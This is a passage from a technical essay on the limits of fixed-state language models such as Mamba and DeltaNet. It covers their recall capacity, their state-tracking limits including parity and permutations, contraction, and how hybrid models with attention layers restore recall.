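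For Mamba-130M this limit is high. Its state has 589,824 entries, which at 16 bits each hold 9.4 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state could hold about 600,000 such tokens. The inputs stored for the short convolution could hold about 110,000 more. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so in principle the model could store more of it.

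A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies text by searching the original for the last few tokens it wrote, then writing the token that follows them. It makes mistakes only when the original contains the same short sequence more than once.

### Why recall fails much earlier

In tests, fixed-state models fail to recall text far smaller than their state could hold. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the best transformer copied nearly all strings of 1,000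 letters.

In one test, pretrained Mamba models and Pythia models, a family of transformers trained on the same data, each read a phone book and then had to give one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text.

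The order of the question and the text matters. In another test, the models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. When the sequence came before the string, Mamba did as well as the best transformer, since it could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on long strings because it had to store the whole string.

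Two years later, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, distinguished what the memory can hold from how a model learns to use it in normal training. They first trained single layers to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. A layer copied about one token correctly for every 30 values in its state. Each token carries 12 bits, so the layers recovered only about 0.4 bits per stored value.

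Interference explains much of this loss. Linear attention adds up products of values and keys in one matrix. Reading it with key k_j returns

v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i,

if the keys have length 1. The other values disappear only if their keys are at right angles to k_j, and a matrix with 128 columns has room for just 128 keys at right angles to each other. A layer can recall more items than that, because it only has to pick the right token from a list, but the errors increase as the matrix fills up.

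If each token takes 30 state values to store, a Mamba-130M layer would hold about 800 tokens. All 24 layers would hold about 20,000, a thirtieth of the counting limit, if they could divide the text perfectly. The ratio comes from linear attention, but *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) also predicts Mamba's recall from its dimensions, using a theory that covers a simplified Mamba and a synthetic task. Lindqvist and Orvieto found their results consistent with that paper.

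Normal training leaves much of even this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a pretrained transformer and a pretrained DeltaNet, both with about 340 million parameters. They gave each model a passage of 2,048 tokens, then fed it a copy one token at a time and had it predict each next token. The transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could get about 50% right without having seen the passage.

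After training on copying, with its architecture and state size unchanged, DeltaNet predicted 99.8% of the tokens in a 4,096-token copy. But its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Gentler changes to the training did less harm. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Doing this for the last fifth of training improved the fixed-state models by an average of 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents, and raised perplexity by 2.0. A model trained this way from the start reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a normally trained transformer.

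A likely reason for the poor recall is that predicting ordinary text seldom requires it. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet fails to recall such pairs over long distances, even though a small state would be enough in principle. More of the same training may not help. In the same paper, a model with 77 million parameters predicted text better after training on five times as many tokens, but its recall of pairs got worse at every distance.

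### Keeping track of changes

State tracking means working out the current situation from a sequence of changes. The simplest example is parity. If a light is initially off, it is on after an odd number of flips of its switch, and a two-state automaton can track this.

A harder task is to work out where each of five balls in a row ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3". The order of the instructions affects the result, whereas flips of a switch can come in any order. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking chess moves and following variables in a computer program can involve the same problem.

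Researchers have proved that Mamba can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1.

Mamba falls into TC⁰ because its transitions are diagonal. Each state entry is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by all the transition factors since it arrived, and shallow circuits can multiply a long list of numbers. Multiplying a long list of matrices is probably harder, because it would solve the five-ball problem. Each swap of two balls is a matrix, and the product of these matrices gives the final arrangement. Most researchers believe this problem is outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

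Transformers are also limited to TC⁰, so this result gives them no advantage over Mamba. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, however, classical recurrent networks learned to compose permutations with a single layer, while Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

Parity is in TC⁰, but Mamba cannot solve it at every length with limited precision. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves this for all diagonal models whose transition factors are never negative. In a long run of flips, the same update applies at every step, and with a non-negative factor each state entry keeps moving in one direction. It either approaches a limit or grows without bound. If the entries approach limits, consecutive states eventually become too similar to tell apart, although each flip changes the parity.

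Sarrof and colleagues also showed that the finite-automaton patterns these models can handle are exactly the star-free ones, which never require counting in cycles. Strings of the form 010101 are star-free because they can be recognized by checking that they start with 0, end with 1 and never contain 00 or 11. Remembering the last value written is also star-free, and a two-layer Mamba can do it at any length. Transformers often have trouble with it on long inputs.

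If opening and closing quotation marks look different, a model can tell from the latest mark whether it is inside a quotation. If both are the same straight mark, it has to track whether the number of marks so far is odd, which is the parity problem. A monitor with a few states can check the text in either case, but Mamba may be unable to follow the rule over a long text. These limits apply to reading a given text in one pass, but a model that is generating text can write down a running result and read it back.

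### Transitions that restore tracking

A negative transition factor makes parity easy to compute. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a recurrence with one state value, h, that starts at 0. An input of 0 leaves h unchanged and an input of 1 replaces it with 1 − h, so h is 1 when the number of 1s read so far is odd and 0 when it is even.

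Replacing each factor s in Mamba with 2s − 1 extended the range of the factors from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. This raised Mamba's parity score from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect) on strings several times longer than those in training. Its general language modelling performance stayed about the same.

Changing sign isn't enough to count in threes, because repeatedly multiplying by a real number can cycle through at most two values. A rotation by 120 degrees returns to its starting point after three steps. Mamba-3 uses rotations, and in Lahoti and colleagues' tests it scored 100% on parity, compared with 2.3% without rotations and 0.9% for Mamba-2.

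Mamba-3 rotates fixed pairs of values, and two rotations of the same pair have the same effect in either order, but the five-ball problem needs operations whose order matters. Delta-rule models can provide them, because the matrix I − βkkᵀ becomes a reflection when β is 2 and k has length 1. With k = (1/√2, −1/√2), for instance, this reflection swaps two values. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a model with enough layers, each using products of enough such matrices, can recognise every pattern a finite automaton can. In experiments, their one-layer DeltaNet with β allowed to range up to 2 learned to track swaps of five objects. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a similar reflection to Mamba-3.

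These changes make the invariants harder to find. The extended Mamba loses the weighted-average bound because the factor changes while the input term stays the same. For example, when the original factor is e^(−10), the new one is about −0.9999. Inputs that alternate in sign can then push the state to about 11,000 times the size of a single input term. In the original model, a large timescale clears the old state instead of flipping its sign.

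Bounding values that are rotated calls for discs instead of boxes, and bounding values that are reflected in changing directions calls for a ball around a whole group of them. A ball is less precise than a box. If 128 values each lie between −1 and 1, the smallest ball that contains all the combinations has radius 11.3, so it allows any single value to reach 11.3. Even a ball can't bound DeltaNet's memory, which can grow without limit.

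Tracking can also make an invariant simpler if the verifier includes a monitor. In Grazzi and colleagues' parity recurrence, the interval from 0 to 1 is an invariant, but it contains no information about parity. The two combined states "h = 0 and even" and "h = 1 and odd" also form an invariant, which describes the model's behaviour exactly. A trained network would follow this pattern only approximately, so the verifier would have to find a small region around each state.

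### Contraction and forgetting

Contraction makes a layer easier to verify, but it also erases information about earlier inputs. Suppose two runs have different pasts and then receive the same inputs. If every transition factor is at most 0.99, the gap between their states shrinks by at least 1% per step and eventually becomes too small for the output network to separate the two pasts. A strictly contracting layer therefore cannot solve parity for texts of every length, because odd and even pasts must remain distinguishable however long the text continues. For the same reason, it cannot retain the last written value indefinitely.

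The next table gives the half-life of the old content for three constant factors. The last two columns give the largest possible state if no input or target exceeds 1.

| Transition factor a | Half-life in steps | State with h′ = a h + u | State with h′ = a h + (1 − a) u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 1 |

In the third column, which includes gated linear attention, the size of the input term does not depend on the factor, so a longer memory means a larger bound. The weighted average in the last column keeps its bound of 1, but at a factor of 0.999 a new token moves the state only 0.1% of the way to its target.

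A selective model can work around this by changing the factor. With a factor of 0.05, it takes in 95% of an important token, and if it then switches to 0.999, half of that content remains after 693 tokens. A factor closer to 1 makes the content last longer, and the bound on the state is still 1. A bounded state can therefore retain content for a long time, though a guaranteed rate of contraction limits how long.

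The number format also limits how slowly old content can decay. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a constant factor in that format either halves the old content in about 177 steps or fewer, or does not reduce it at all.

The released Mamba code stays close to a weighted average, but Mamba-3 can depart from it because A also depends on the input by default. If Δ_t is 1 and A is −0.001, the factor is about 0.999 and the multiplier on the input can still be close to 1, so the bound is about 1,000. Lahoti and colleagues found that a version with a fixed A performs similarly, so a designer who wants a tighter bound could use that version.

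Trained models do not always learn to retain information, even when their equations allow it. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained six kinds of single-layer model to copy 4,096 random tokens. They froze the memory during copying, so any information loss happened while the model was reading.

| Layer | What happens to the old state | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | nothing | 3,743 |
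| DeltaNet | erasure under the current key | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one decay factor per memory matrix, and erasure | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one decay factor per memory matrix | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | a separate factor for each channel | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | a separate factor for each channel, and erasure | 1,988 |

The two layers with separate factors copied worst, because many of their channels never learned factors close enough to 1. Mamba also has separate factors, which make its box invariants simple. Linear attention, which copied best, has no bounded invariant for arbitrary inputs.

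When a contracting model's output is fed back as its input, it can still retain information forever by repeating it. In the two-token model, the effect of an old input halves in fewer than seven steps, yet after a prompt of sixteen b's the model emits b forever. Contraction brings runs together only if they receive the same inputs, and here the prompt determines all the later inputs.

### Released models and their attention layers

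The purely fixed-state language models in these comparisons have at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Lindqvist and Orvieto describe poor recall as a major obstacle to wider use of such models. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use fixed-state layers mainly in hybrids, and report that large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and the developers of Kimi and Qwen match comparable transformers while running much more efficiently.

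Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, describe how three model families with public weights arrange their layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, repeats a pattern of Mamba and attention layers. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs attention and Mamba side by side within each block.

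A small share of attention layers is enough to restore recall. Lahoti and colleagues also trained a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer. The table compares its accuracy with that of the pure models on SWDE and FDA, two tests of extracting facts from documents.

| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5% | 23.4% |
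| Hybrid, five Mamba-3 layers to one attention layer | 58.5% | 65.9% |

Afendulev and colleagues examined what each kind of memory contributes in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let a model read a context, deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and then asked it a question. When looking up items from the context, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the cache but got none right with only the recurrent state.

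The result was reversed when the models were instructed to answer in a particular language. They kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent state, but almost never followed the instruction with only the cache. Deleting one memory puts a model in an unnatural situation, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

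An invariant for the recurrent state might therefore help prove something about the language or persona of a hybrid model's answers, but it would hardly help prove anything about which facts the model repeats. Even a proof about language or persona would have to cover the attention layers, because their outputs feed into the recurrent layers.

Every full-attention layer also reintroduces a cache that grows with the text, so a summary such as the set K is needed again. With the 3:1 pattern of Qwen3.5, the cache is a quarter as large as it would be if every layer used full attention.

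Windowed attention would make the state constant again, but the counting limit would then apply to the whole model. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) puts such models in the same class as Mamba, with constant computation per token and limited recall. Exact recall of anything before the window would depend on what the recurrent layers pass on. In the two hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, the recurrent state could not support such recall, though Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that developers could train it to do better.
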